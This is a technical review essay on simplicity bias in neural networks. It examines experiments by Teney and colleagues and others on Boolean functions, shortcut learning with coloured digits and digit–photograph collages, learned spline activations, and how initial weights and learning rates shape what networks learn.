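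| Outputs | The rule on five bits | Lempel–Ziv complexity | Bits that change the answer | Performance on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0011, eight times | copy the fourth bit | 20 | 1 | good |
| 1001, eight times | answer 1 if the last two bits are equal | 20 | 2 | poor |
| parity | report whether the number of 1s is even or odd | 45 | 5 | worse than guessing |

The first two functions are equally complex when measured by compression, yet the networks learned the first and had trouble learning the second. The second function also never appeared among 100 million random networks, so its prior probability is far below what its compressed length suggests. It is a small modular sum that depends on whether the sum of two bits is even, and parity applies the same rule to all five bits.

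Compression also fails to identify parity as a simple rule. Parity scores 45, slightly higher than the 42.5 of an irregular string that the researchers chose as an example of a complex function. For this family of targets, the number of bits that can change the answer predicts difficulty better than compressed length does. More generally, *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that every predictor can count as biased towards simplicity under some measure of description length, so calling networks "biased towards simplicity" is largely uninformative unless the measure is specified.

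Frequency does not explain the whole conflict, however. If a mismatch in frequency were the only obstacle, larger weights should have helped tanh networks learn parity. In tests with 128-bit inputs and up to 16,384 training examples, the researchers reported no weight spread at which the networks could learn the harder targets, including the parity of all 128 bits. The networks could learn the easiest target, which copies one bit, at σ_w = 1 and 2, but even then they needed more data when the weights were larger.

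Several differences between the experiments could explain why scale helped in one and not in the other. A number from 0 to 15 has neighbours on both sides, so training examples can trace out a wave along it, while a bit has only two values. The Boolean networks used tanh, which turns into a step when its input is large, and the successful modular networks included sine and Gaussian units. The prefactor also stays in place during training, whereas the initial weights can change. The amount of data matters too, since the σ_w = 1 networks generalised well on parity and on the 1001 pattern without an increase in scale when trained on 100 of the 128 seven-bit inputs. Teney and colleagues don't state how many numbers each input contains or what share of the possible inputs they used for training, so it is hard to tell how far the amount of data accounts for their result.

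### Why a matching complexity is not enough

The Boolean results contradict the third proposition of the Neural Redshift hypothesis if it is read as a general rule. On the most complex targets, the network with σ_w = 8 produces functions whose complexity is closer to the target's, but both networks perform poorly.

The activation functions that failed on the modular sums at every prefactor are a second kind of exception. A single number can't describe what these networks tend to compute. Random tanh networks produce plateaus separated by sharp edges, while sine networks produce waves, and the two can have the same average frequency. To fit a modular sum, a network needs evenly spaced bands along the direction in which the sum increases. A sine unit with equal weights provides these bands directly. Tanh units would have to place an edge at each change of label, and training examples from one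 part of the input range would not determine where the edges belong in another.

In their 2025 search for better activation functions, Teney and colleagues concluded that researchers still need ways to describe a network's biases beyond "complexity".

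## Coloured digits: sweeping the signal size from small to large

The modular sums contained only one pattern to learn. To test whether signal size also affects the choice between a simple pattern and a complex one, Teney and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, each beside a band of colour, and varied the prefactor p. Networks with tanh, Gaussian and sine activations relied on the colour when p was small and recognised the digits best when p was intermediate. The reason for this effect of p is less clear, because p changes both the size of the training steps and the complexity of the starting function.

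### Building a dataset with two cues

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Teney's group turned the ten labels into numbers between 0 and 1, so the network outputs a number instead of choosing a class. They attached a column of pixels to each image, all in a single shade of grey that the paper calls the colour. The shade's brightness follows the label, except in 3% of the training images, where they made it random.

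An MNIST image is 28 pixels high, so the column repeats its value 28 times. A network can read that value with a linear rule that averages the 28 pixels. No such simple rule gives the value of a handwritten digit, because a 3 shares much of its ink with an 8 but not with a 4.

Because 3% of the shades are random, the digit is a slightly better cue than the shade in training. If the ten labels are equally spaced and the random shades come from the same ten values, a network that always answers 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.102, and one that follows the shade has an error of 0.006, about 94% less. To remove the remaining error, the network must either read the digits or memorise the roughly 1,800 images with random shades. A network that memorises them can fit the training data perfectly and still follow the shade on new images.

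The networks had two layers of 64 units, probably both hidden, since the paper leaves the output layer out of its layer counts elsewhere. Teney and colleagues trained them to minimise squared error using Adam with a learning rate of 0.002. Training ran for 10,000 steps without early stopping, and each step used the whole training set.

They then tested every network on two sets of images. The digit score comes from a set where the digit determines the label and the shade is random. The colour score comes from a set where the shade determines the label and the digit is random. Each score is 1 minus the mean absolute error, so a perfect score is 1.

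### What happened as the prefactor rose

The results are given only as curves, for values of p between 0 and 4. The Lempel–Ziv complexity of the untrained networks rose with p for all three activation functions. Networks learned the colour more easily at small p. The digit score peaked at an intermediate p and then fell, most steeply for sine networks, whose complexity also rose fastest.

Teney and colleagues say the peak occurs where the complexity the network is biased towards most closely matches that of the digit task. On this account, a smaller p biases networks towards functions as simple as the colour rule, while a larger p biases them towards functions more complex than digit recognition needs. The researchers stress in their conference slides that the best p is specific to the task, so engineers couldn't copy it to other data.

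The left-hand side of the curves can be explained without any measure of complexity. At p = 0 every activation function receives zero, so the network gives the same answer for every image. When p is just above zero, tanh and sine networks are almost linear, so they can detect the shade but can't recognise digits well. Training can make the network less linear by increasing the weights, but they have further to grow when p is small.

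Sine networks gain complexity quickly because p both raises the frequencies of their waves and strengthens the higher-frequency waves relative to the lower ones. In *Fast Training of Sinusoidal Neural Fields via Scaling Initialization*, Yeom, Lee and Lee (2024) analysed a network with two sine layers of one unit each. The first layer's weight sets the frequency of its wave, and the second layer adds waves at odd multiples of that frequency. As long as the second layer's weight is not too large, multiplying it by p multiplies the strength of each wave relative to the previous one by roughly p². A prefactor of 2 would therefore double the base frequency and roughly quadruple the ratio of each higher wave's strength to that of the one before.

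The right-hand side of the curves is harder to interpret. The paper doesn't separately measure how complex the digit task is. It places the "match" wherever the digit score is best, so any curve with a peak would fit. A stricter test would compare the three activation functions. If matching complexity is what matters, their digit scores should peak at about the same complexity, even if they need different values of p to reach it. The observation about sine networks gives some support to this idea, but it compares slopes across three activation functions that also differ in other ways. The complexity measure comes from images that look like static, so it may not describe how the networks treat digits.

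Ordinary overfitting could also cause the decline. Yeom and colleagues trained sine networks to reproduce images from some of their pixels. As they increased the initial weights, the networks fitted those pixels faster but predicted the others less well, although a moderate increase did almost no harm. Their data contained no shortcut, so large signals can hurt generalisation without one. Giving every training image a random band could test whether this also happens with the coloured digits. If the digit score still peaked at the same p, the shortcut would account only for the rising part of the curve.

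### What score counts as chance

The labels here are spread between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer is often close to the correct one. Teney and colleagues nonetheless treat the score as if it were accuracy on a yes-or-no task, with 0.5 as chance, which would be right if every label were 0 or 1.

For ten equally spaced and equally common labels, the average distance between two independent random labels is

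(10² − 1) / (3 × 10) = 3.3 steps

Each step is 1/9, so the mean absolute error is 0.367 and the score is 0.63. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.72, because the labels are 1/18, 3/18, 5/18, 7/18 or 9/18 away from that answer, an average of 0.278. The same arithmetic gives the scores for some other simple strategies.

| What the network outputs | Digit score | Colour score |
|---|---|---|
| the value shown by the shade | 0.63 | 1.00 |
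| the value shown by the digit | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| the average of the two | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 for every image | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| a random label | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0 for every image | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A network that relies completely on the shade therefore has a digit score of 0.63. A network would score 0.5 if, for example, it answered 0 every time. The vertical axis of the published plots runs from 0.5 to 1, so a network that ignores both cues and always answers 0.5 would appear more than two-fifths of the way up.

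A network can therefore raise its digit score from 0.63 to 0.72 without reading any digits, by following the shade less closely and giving answers nearer the middle. Only a score above 0.72 shows that it has learned something about the digits. The correction doesn't change which values of p give better scores than others, so digit performance is still best at an intermediate p. But the height of the curve above 0.5 overstates how much the networks learned about the digits.

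The two scores also limit each other. Suppose the digit in an image stands for d, the shade stands for c, and the network answers f. Then

|f − d| + |f − c| ≥ |d − c|

Both test sets pair digits with shades at random, so the right-hand side averages 0.367 in each, and the two scores can total at most about 1.63. They reach that total only when every answer lies between the digit's value and the shade's value.

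Adding the colour and digit scores can help explain the decline at large p. If the networks were going back to the shortcut, the colour score would rise as the digit score fell, and the total could stay near 1.63. If they were getting worse at using both cues, the total would drop. The complexity explanation predicts a drop, because a network biased towards functions too complex for the digits should be even less suited to the shade. A drop would rule out a return to the shortcut but wouldn't confirm the complexity explanation, because overfitting and unstable training would also lower the total.

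### The prefactor also changes the step size

Teney and colleagues chose a prefactor to avoid side effects on optimisation, but it has some of its own, which become visible when it is absorbed into the weights. Define V = pW and c = pb. Each layer then computes

φ(p(Wx + b)) = φ(Vx + c)

The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with no prefactor, and its initial weights are p times the usual size. Training adjusts W, but the function depends on V, which changes p times as much as W does.

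With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, the chain rule adds another factor of p. The gradient for W is p times the gradient for V, so each step moves V by ηp² times its gradient. At p = 4, this is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 16.

Adam removes one of the two factors. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed it to divide a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Multiplying all the gradients by a constant changes both parts equally and has no effect on the step. The size of a step is usually at most about η, whatever the size of the gradient. But V still moves p times as far as W:

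step in W ≈ η, so step in V ≈ pη

Training with a prefactor of 4 and a learning rate of 0.002 is therefore equivalent to training without a prefactor, with hidden-layer weights that start four times larger and a hidden-layer learning rate of 0.008. With a prefactor of 0.5, the equivalent hidden-layer learning rate is 0.001. The output layer has no activation function after it, so its learning rate stays at 0.002 for every prefactor.

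This equivalence is exact apart from a tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) proves the general rule for AdamW, a variant of Adam. If one version of a network stores a weight at s times its size in an equivalent version, the two follow the same path only if the first version also uses s times the learning rate for that weight. It must also divide the tiny constant and any weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) by s. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) describes similar equivalences under SGD and Adam, and notes that operations such as gradient clipping, which caps the size of gradients, can break them.

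The effect can be large in practice. Kim took a partly trained language model with 123.8 million parameters and rescaled pairs of its weight matrices so that the changes cancelled out. The model's error was almost the same when training restarted, but by the end its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was 3.78 higher than the unaltered model's.

The prefactor does keep the size of each step relative to the weights constant. In the first layer of the coloured-digit networks, the default initialisation gives weights with a typical size of about 0.05, and an Adam step of 0.002 is about 4% of that. At p = 4, the weights and the step are both four times larger, so the ratio is the same. Quadrupling the initial weights without a prefactor would instead leave the step at 0.002, which is about 1% of the typical weight.

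Neither method is neutral, and how much they differ depends on the optimiser. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) tests a version of Adam that multiplies each step by the size of the current weights. With that optimiser, quadrupling the hidden-layer weights would have the same effect as setting p = 4.

Absolute step size matters for tanh and sine because the shape of their output depends on the actual size of V. The pixel values of a typical MNIST digit, each between 0 and 1, add up to about 100. If all the weights of a first-layer unit move in the same direction, one Adam step can change the unit's input by about 0.2 at p = 1 and by about 0.8 at p = 4. For a sine unit, 0.8 is about an eighth of a period. Steps this large could make training unstable and lower the digit score even if the starting function were ideal. Sine networks might be affected most, because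 a tanh unit barely responds to changes once its input is large. The steep decline of sine networks therefore fits either explanation.

### Separating the starting function from the steps

Because the researchers set p themselves, the experiment shows that changing p changes which cue these networks use. It shows only a correlation between complexity at initialisation and the cue they use. Anything else that changes with p could produce the same curves, and step size is a strong candidate because it may shift cue use in the same direction. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that a higher learning rate can by itself reduce reliance on spurious features.

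Running the experiment with adjusted learning rates would separate the two. The table shows the settings this would require for p = 1 and p = 4, with the output layer's learning rate fixed at 0.002.

| Run | Prefactor | Hidden-layer learning rate | Initial size of V | Step in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: original, small signals | 1 | 0.002 | usual | 0.002 |
| B: original, large signals | 4 | 0.002 | 4 × usual | 0.008 |
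| C: large start, small steps | 4 | 0.0005 | 4 × usual | 0.002 |
| D: small start, large steps | 1 | 0.008 | usual | 0.008 |

Run C should give nearly the same scores as run B if the starting function determines which cue the network uses, and run D should match run B if the step size determines it. A full version would repeat this comparison for every value of p, because the rise and the fall of the digit score could have different causes.

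Researchers have tried both kinds of change on sine networks that reproduce images. *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions* (2020), which introduced a widely used design for such networks, put a constant factor inside every sine layer and divided the initial weights of the later layers by the same factor. In those layers the signals stayed the same size, but the gradients grew and training sped up. A prefactor can therefore affect optimisation even when the initial weights cancel its effect on the signals.

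Yeom and colleagues compared the two effects. In one set of networks, they enlarged the initial weights and lowered each layer's learning rate to match the unscaled network, as in run C. In another, they kept the usual starting function and raised the learning rates of the early layers, much as in run D. The larger initial weights produced most of the speed-up. The higher learning rates produced only a mild speed-up but did less harm to predictions for unseen pixels.

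This result somewhat supports the explanation based on the starting function. But it concerns how fast a network fits one image, not which of two cues it uses, and a network can fit the training data faster without learning the core feature. The same comparison on the coloured digits would take little compute, since the networks have only 64 units per layer.

Even if run C matched run B, the cause could be the balance between layers rather than complexity, because the prefactor enlarges the hidden-layer weights but not the output weights. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) shows that networks with the same starting function, and so the same measured complexity, can learn differently depending on this balance. Wang built ReLU networks with identical initial features and predictions, and changed only the relative size of each neuron's input and output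 weights. The learned feature ended up shared across all the neurons in one network and concentrated in a single neuron in another. Both networks reached the same final predictions, so this doesn't show that balance changes which cue a network relies on. In further experiments with two competing features, scale also affected how the features were distributed among the neurons.

ReLU networks would be a useful comparison for the coloured digits too. If their biases start at zero, changing p doesn't change their preferred complexity. If the digit score still rose and fell with p, something other than complexity would have to be responsible. The test would have a confound, because a larger p can also move these networks towards the lazy regime. Changing the activation function can also shift a network's preferences, but it changes the gradients too. Teney and colleagues later tried this on images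 that combine digits with photographs.

Training time also complicates the comparison, because every network had the same 10,000 steps. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) tracked a ReLU network on another coloured version of MNIST and found that it predicted the shortcut labels better than the true ones only early in training. The network later learned part of the core feature, reaching a test accuracy of about 92%, compared with more than 98% when trained on ordinary MNIST. If the grey-band networks behave similarly, those with a small p may depend on the shade partly because their smaller steps leave them less far along in learning after 10,000 updates. Run C has the same problem, since its hidden layers learn more slowly than those of run B. Comparing networks at equal training error, as well as after equal numbers of steps, would show how much of the difference comes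 from unfinished training.

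## Digit and photograph collages: changing the activation function

A prefactor makes an activation function steeper or shallower without changing its basic shape. In their 2025 paper on learned activation functions, Teney and colleagues changed the shape as well, using a program to design functions for collages that pair a handwritten digit with a photograph. A ReLU network relied only on the digit. One of the designed functions shifted networks towards the photograph and another shifted them towards the digit, though long training brought networks back to the digit.

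### The collage benchmark

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) introduced the collages. Each image stacks an MNIST digit and a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One class of collages pairs zeros with cars, and the other pairs ones with trucks. The photographs are nearly enough to solve the task, since GoogLeNet, an image classifier, reached 95.4% accuracy using them alone.

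After training networks on the collages, Shah and colleagues replaced one tile in each test image with a tile from another image chosen at random. When they replaced the digits, four standard image classifiers, including GoogLeNet, did no better than guessing. Replacing the photographs had almost no effect on the networks' accuracy or confidence. The results were similar with different activation functions, optimisers and forms of regularisation.

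The researchers also tested whether networks would use a simple cue even when a complex one was more reliable. In one artificial dataset, a single cut along one input coordinate predicted 95% of the labels. Each of the other 49 coordinates predicted every label but required six cuts. Networks used only the simple coordinate and classified about 95% of new examples correctly. When the researchers removed that coordinate, networks reached 100%. For this dataset, complexity can be defined exactly as the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary. The researchers didn't count pieces for the collages, but treated the photograph as the complex cue by analogy.

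Teney and colleagues made the task harder by using all ten digits and all ten photograph classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. In training, both tiles predict the label. In one test set, only the digit predicts the label, and the photograph comes from a random class. The other test set reverses these roles.

As with the coloured digits, the two scores limit each other. If the classes of the two tiles are independent, they agree in only 10% of test images, and in the rest a single answer can match at most one tile. Therefore

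digit accuracy + photograph accuracy ≤ 110%

A network that recognises both tiles perfectly but answers with the digit's class whenever they disagree scores 100% on digits and 10% on photographs. A network that can't recognise photographs at all gets the same scores. Chance-level accuracy on photographs therefore shows that the photograph doesn't decide the answer, but the network may still have learned something about it. The unchanged confidence in the 2020 experiment is stronger evidence that those networks ignored the photographs completely.

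### Learning an activation function

The designed activation functions are linear splines, which are curves made of straight segments. The program stores the height of the curve at about 50 evenly spaced points between −5 and 5. Between neighbouring points z₁ and z₂, with heights g₁ and g₂, the function is

g(z) = g₁ + (g₂ − g₁)(z − z₁)/(z₂ − z₁)

and beyond −5 and 5 it is flat. With points about 0.2 apart, a spline can imitate a ReLU, a sharp step or several periods of a sine.

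The program adjusts the heights by training many networks in turn:

1. It draws new random weights and new samples of training and validation images.
2. An inner loop trains the network on ambiguous collages without changing the spline.
3. An outer loop measures the network's error on validation collages in which only the chosen tile predicts the label, then moves the heights slightly to reduce that error.
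4. The program starts again with the new spline, gradually making the inner training runs longer.

Starting from new weights each time stops the spline from adapting to one network. Changing a height affects the validation error directly, and also indirectly by changing how the weights train. Tracing the indirect effect through a whole training run takes too much memory, so the program usually traces it through only the last five steps.

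The search often gets stuck in poor solutions, so the researchers ran it repeatedly with different settings and kept the best spline. They then fixed that spline and trained a new network on the ambiguous collages in the usual way. They did this for a spline optimised for digits and for one optimised for photographs. The networks were small, with one layer of 32 units.

### Steering between the tiles

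The ReLU network scored no better than the 10% chance level on photographs. The spline optimised for photographs raised that score, and the spline optimised for digits moved the network towards the digits. The published version plots these accuracies but doesn't give the numbers, so chance is the only exact figure. The plot also includes a ReLU network trained on collages in which only the photograph predicts the label. The plot's photograph axis ends at 50%, so even that network got no more than about half the photographs right, and the network with the spline optimised for photographs did worse.

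Teney and colleagues also plot each network's path during training, with digit accuracy on one axis and photograph accuracy on the other. All the networks start near 10% on both, then follow clearly different paths depending on the activation function. After long enough training, though, the network ends up relying mainly on the simple features, here the digits.

They repeated the experiment with photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) in place of the CIFAR-10 tiles. The paths were less distinct, but the best accuracies on the two tiles still depended on the activation function.

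### Why long training favours the digits

The drift back may happen because the photographs are too hard for such a small network. A network that follows the photographs but can classify only half of them still gets many training labels wrong, unless it memorises the images. Using the digits is an easy way to correct those mistakes, so gradient descent keeps increasing their influence. If so, the drift should be weaker in a larger network that can classify the photographs well, though the paper doesn't test this. Rich and lazy training also become more alike late in training on photographs of faces and birds, so early differences in cue use can fade in other settings too.

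Because of the drift, the result depends on which training step is used. In all their experiments, Teney and colleagues used the network saved at the step with the best validation accuracy. If they chose that step using collages in which only the photograph was informative, those images both shaped the spline and favoured a step before the network came to rely on the digits. Choosing the step with ambiguous validation images would show how much the spline alone steers the network toward the photograph.

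The researchers conclude that simplicity bias depends on how well the architecture suits the data and is not an inevitable effect of stochastic gradient descent. The comparison supports the claim about architecture, because only the activation function changed between networks. But the drift shows that the cue a network uses also depends on the amount of training.

### Separating shape from scale

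Rescaling a ReLU's input cannot turn the function into a wave or a step, so replacing ReLU with a spline changes the network in a way that no prefactor could. The results show that this change can affect which tile the network uses.

It is less clear how much the steering depends on shape when the spline is compared with other curved activation functions. A spline can become steeper or pack its bends closer together, which has the same effect as a larger prefactor. For example, a spline that traces tanh(4z) is equivalent to a tanh with a prefactor of 4. The collage experiment doesn't include a tanh or sine network with a tuned prefactor, so it can't show whether scale alone would have steered the network as well.

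The size of the signals also determines which part of the spline a network uses. Signals between −0.5 and 0.5 reach only about five of the 50 points, while signals beyond 5 fall on the flat ends. As the weights grow in training, the same spline can start to act like a different function. Teney and colleagues limited this with spectral normalisation, which rescales each weight matrix to fix the most it can stretch any input. The steering was slightly clearer with this normalisation, as one would expect if the effect of a shape depends on scale.

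A steeper spline can speed up training, as a larger prefactor can, and the researchers used the same learning rate of 0.01 throughout. The outer loop could therefore select a spline partly because it makes the network learn photographs faster in the time available.

The same researchers did correct for step size in a separate experiment on tables of data. They trained tanh networks with prefactors from 0.01 to 8 and divided the learning rate by the prefactor. With RMSprop, the optimiser they used, this correction cancels the prefactor's effect on the steps in the hidden layers, as it does with Adam. Tuning the prefactor still helped the networks catch up with decision trees, which usually do better on such data. This suggests that a prefactor does more than change the step size. However, the tables contained no deliberate shortcut, and the correction also slowed learning in the output layer.

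### What the method needs to know

The information that the photograph is the core feature comes from the validation images, in which someone has already separated the two cues and decided which one should determine the label. The ambiguous training set does not contain this information. If the digit were the core feature, the spline optimised for photographs would make shortcut learning worse.

Anyone who has such validation images could also add them to the training set. The paper doesn't compare the two approaches, so it is unclear whether learning an activation function is a better use of the images. Teney and colleagues present the method as a tool for studying what networks tend to learn, and say they don't claim that it solves the problem of changing conditions.

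The experiment also does not show that the photograph spline works by raising complexity, because the paper reports no complexity measurements for the collage networks. The outer loop searches for activation functions that reduce validation error, whether or not they raise complexity. In another of the paper's experiments, on house numbers, ReLU networks and networks with learned activations had different accuracies at the same measured complexity, so the search can find useful differences that the complexity measure does not capture.

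### Why higher complexity is not a general remedy

On ordinary image classification, where there was no shortcut, the learned activation functions hardly improved on ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended near GELU. When it started from a flat line, it ended at wave-like functions that performed about as well as ReLU despite their very different shape.

ReLU already suits photographs when they are the only cue, so the photograph spline probably helps by making photographs easier to learn relative to digits, rather than by making the network a better photograph classifier. The spline might cause some of the remaining gap in accuracy. Training a network with that spline on unambiguous photographs would test this.

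Results differed in a regression version of the tasks, where the network had to output the class as a single number, as in the coloured-digit experiment. Learned activations then helped, and more complex networks tended to be more accurate. Teney and colleagues measured complexity here by total variation, which adds up the changes in a network's output along a line between two training images, after subtracting the straight-line trend. The images were the same in both versions, so the best level of complexity depends on how the labels are represented as well as on the images. The collages used classification, which is another reason the best setting for the coloured digits may not suit them.

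The regression tests also show how specific a learned activation can be to its dataset. The researchers used the function learned on each dataset to train networks on all four. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after rounding outputs to the nearest class. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

| Activation function | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
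| ReLU | 76.7 | 73.9 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
| Learned on MNIST | 79.7 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 18.2 |
| Learned on Fashion-MNIST | 64.3 | 75.1 | 39.7 | 23.7 |
| Learned on SVHN | 61.0 | 73.2 | 54.1 | 19.2 |
| Learned on CIFAR-10 | 57.6 | 74.5 | 41.0 | 22.6 |

The activation function learned on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy on that dataset by 6.5 percentage points but lowered it by 19.1 points on MNIST. A function learned on all four datasets together raised accuracy by only 0.4 points on average.

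Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into a similar problem in *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (2026). They had language models write candidate functions as code, then scored each function by how well small networks using it predicted artificial data outside their training range. The search often rediscovered GELU. One new function, which also used statistics from the whole batch of examples, cut the error on the artificial data to about a third of ReLU's, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.7% to 88.6%.

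The best level of complexity varies even among tests of robustness. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted CLIP, OpenAI's family of models that match images with text, by smoothing the activation functions in some models and rescaling the layer normalisation in others. Models with a stronger simplicity bias did better on images from changed conditions, while more complex models better resisted direct adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to cause a mistake. But Chang and colleagues measured simplicity by comparing sensitivity to coarse and fine image detail, which is different from the frequency of the function a network computes. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that complex cues can be unreliable too, so a bias towards complexity could also favour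 the wrong cue.

Learned activation functions can bring large gains on tasks that suit standard networks poorly. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, used splines as the activation functions in small transformers and found that the models learned two arithmetic tasks two to three times faster. But many of the functions learned for one algorithmic task did worse than the standard design on another. On ordinary text and computer code, the gains were small but carried over better between datasets. A search that began from GELU usually found a slightly better function for text and code, so GELU seems further from the best choice for language than for image classification.

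## Fitting a single image: does a complex start cause a complex solution?

Networks that compute complex functions before training tend to compute complex functions afterwards. Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues (2022), in *How You Start Matters for Generalization*, argue that high frequencies in the starting function cause high frequencies in the solution. Teney and colleagues argue that the architecture's bias towards a certain level of complexity shapes both, and that neither causes the other. If the starting function is the cause, engineers could steer a network by pretraining it on something simple or complex. Otherwise, they would have to change its activation function or the size of its weights.

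Both groups use coordinate networks, which take a position as input and return the value there, such as a pixel's brightness. The networks are trained on only some of the positions, and their output at the others shows how they fill the gaps. These tasks contain no shortcut, but they let us see the whole learned function as a picture.

### The case for the starting function

The idea appeared before either paper in *Understanding training and generalization in deep learning by Fourier analysis* (2018), which separates the frequencies that the training data determine from higher ones that they don't. Gradient descent pushes the higher frequencies in no particular direction, so they stay small if the initial weights are small and large if the initial weights are large.

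Ramasinghe and colleagues first fitted networks to eight points from a sum of two slow waves. As they added layers, the ReLU networks' fits stayed smooth, while those of the Gaussian and sine networks became more erratic. The functions that the Gaussian and sine networks started from also gained high frequencies with depth. But adding layers changes the architecture too, so either the architecture or the more complex start could explain the erratic fits.

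Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which they kept the architecture fixed. They sampled the wave sin(πx) at points one unit apart, and an ordinary ReLU network fitted those points with the same slow wave. They then trained another ReLU network, first on sin(10πx), which is ten times faster, and then on the same points. This network added the slow wave but kept the fast one.

This happens because the fast wave completes exactly five cycles between one point and the next, so it has the same value at all of them. If the points lie on the peaks and troughs of the slow wave, that value is zero, and sin(πx) + sin(10πx) fits them perfectly. Removing the fast wave therefore wouldn't reduce the training error that gradient descent minimises.

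The researchers extended the test to nine image classifiers. They trained each one first on randomly shuffled labels, which makes the function more complex, and then on the correct labels. Every network reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but those pretrained on shuffled labels did worse on new images than those trained only on the correct labels. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 results.

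| Network | Test accuracy from random weights | Test accuracy after pretraining on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 86.7% | 80.9% |
| VGG16 | 88.2% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 87.2% | 62.7% |
| ConvMixer | 86.7% | 49.3% |

Accuracy also fell on three other sets of photographs. However, memorising shuffled labels changes the weights and internal features as well as the function's frequencies, so the high frequencies may not have caused the whole drop.

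An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that the starting function doesn't fully explain the complexity of the solution. The researchers pretrained a Gaussian network to output a constant, the simplest possible function, then trained it on a few points from slow waves. It still reached an erratic solution. A Gaussian network with small random weights also started with low frequencies, but it reached a smooth solution. Ramasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference to learning speed, because high frequencies in the pretrained network began to change before the low ones had settled. Both starting functions were simple, so the difference must come from the weights that produced them.

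### Shuffling the trained weights

Teney and colleagues trained three-layer networks on the photograph they had used for the network with no preferred frequency, again using only 40% of the pixels. ReLU networks smoothed over fine detail. Tanh, Gaussian and sine networks filled in the missing pixels with high-frequency patterns when their initial weights were large. The same differences appeared when the networks were trained only on the peaks and troughs of an artificial image made of two perpendicular waves.

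The initial weight size also affected the trained ReLU networks, although it had made almost no difference to random ones. The researchers suspect that large initial weights make it harder for training to reach a complex solution.

Randomly rearranging the weights within each layer of a trained network is a way to find out where the network stores its complexity. This keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys the connections that training built. After shuffling, ReLU networks computed functions as simple as those they computed before training. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations lost some of their complexity but stayed more complex than before training.

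A small example shows why the two groups differ. Three ReLU units can build a narrow bump:

max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 0.1) + max(0, x − 0.2)

The bump rises from 0 to 0.1 and returns to zero at x = 0.2. This works only because the output weights 1, −2 and 1 cancel. If shuffling puts them in the order −2, 1, 1, the bump becomes a slope that falls to −0.3 and levels off. A tanh unit with an input weight of 20 makes a sharp edge by itself, and if shuffling moves the 20 to another unit, that unit makes a sharp edge instead.

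Training did produce large weights of this kind. In runs on one ninth of the pixels, a few weights became very large while most stayed near their original size. The average weight size therefore changed little, even though the growth in those few weights matters for tanh and sine networks.

### Whether the effect of the start wears off

Teney and colleagues then pretrained ReLU and tanh networks on high-frequency waves and fine-tuned them on lower-frequency waves in a different direction. Early in fine-tuning, the tanh networks kept much more of the high-frequency pattern than the ReLU networks. After enough fine-tuning steps, the effect of pretraining disappeared.

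They also shuffled the pretrained weights before fine-tuning. The ReLU networks then showed no high-frequency bias, but the tanh networks still had high-frequency components after fine-tuning. The shuffled tanh networks no longer computed the pretrained function, so the effect must have come from the sizes of their weights.

The researchers call these results preliminary and report them without numbers. They still conclude that the results disprove a causal link between complexity before and after training, and suggest that Ramasinghe and colleagues stopped training too early.

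Extra training steps alone are unlikely to explain the disagreement. Ramasinghe and colleagues report that the training error reached zero while the fast wave was still present. With squared error, the gradient is then also zero, so further steps change nothing. The amount of data could matter more. If the fine-tuning points are close together, a leftover fast wave causes errors at many of them, and training removes it. Teney and colleagues don't state how many points they used for fine-tuning.

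An earlier theorem describes a case where the effect of the start never wears off. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, studied lazy training on regression tasks. Let f₀ be the starting function, and let S(y) be the function the same network would learn from training values y if its output started at zero. The trained function is then

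f = S(y) + [f₀ − S(f₀)]

where S(f₀) is the result of fitting the starting function's own values at the training points. The bracket is the part of the starting function that those points fail to capture. It equals zero at every training point, so it adds no training error and remains however long training lasts. Since networks tend to fit points with low frequencies, the bracket consists mainly of high ones.

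Zhang and colleagues also found a way to remove the starting function without shrinking the weights. They make two copies of a network with identical initial weights θ and θ′, and train the combination

(f_θ(x) − f_θ′(x)) / √2

The copies cancel at the start, so the output is zero everywhere, but the tangent kernel is the same as for a single network. When very wide ReLU networks with weights ten times the usual size were trained on ten points from a sine wave, the ordinary network fluctuated between the points, while the one with a zero start was flatter. A zero start also reduced the test error on house prices and improved learning on handwritten digits in a network outside the lazy regime.

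This is direct evidence that the starting function can affect the solution when the weight scale stays the same. It can do so even in ReLU networks, whose starting functions are simple in shape, because weights ten times larger in each of three layers make the output roughly a thousand times larger. Fourier complexity ignores overall size, so it doesn't reflect this increase. Even a small share of high frequencies in such a large function can leave visible fluctuations.

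### Starting function and weight scale as separate causes

The fine-tuning experiments refute the claim that a complex starting function guarantees a complex solution. They don't show that the starting function has no influence, and the theorem gives conditions under which its influence is permanent.

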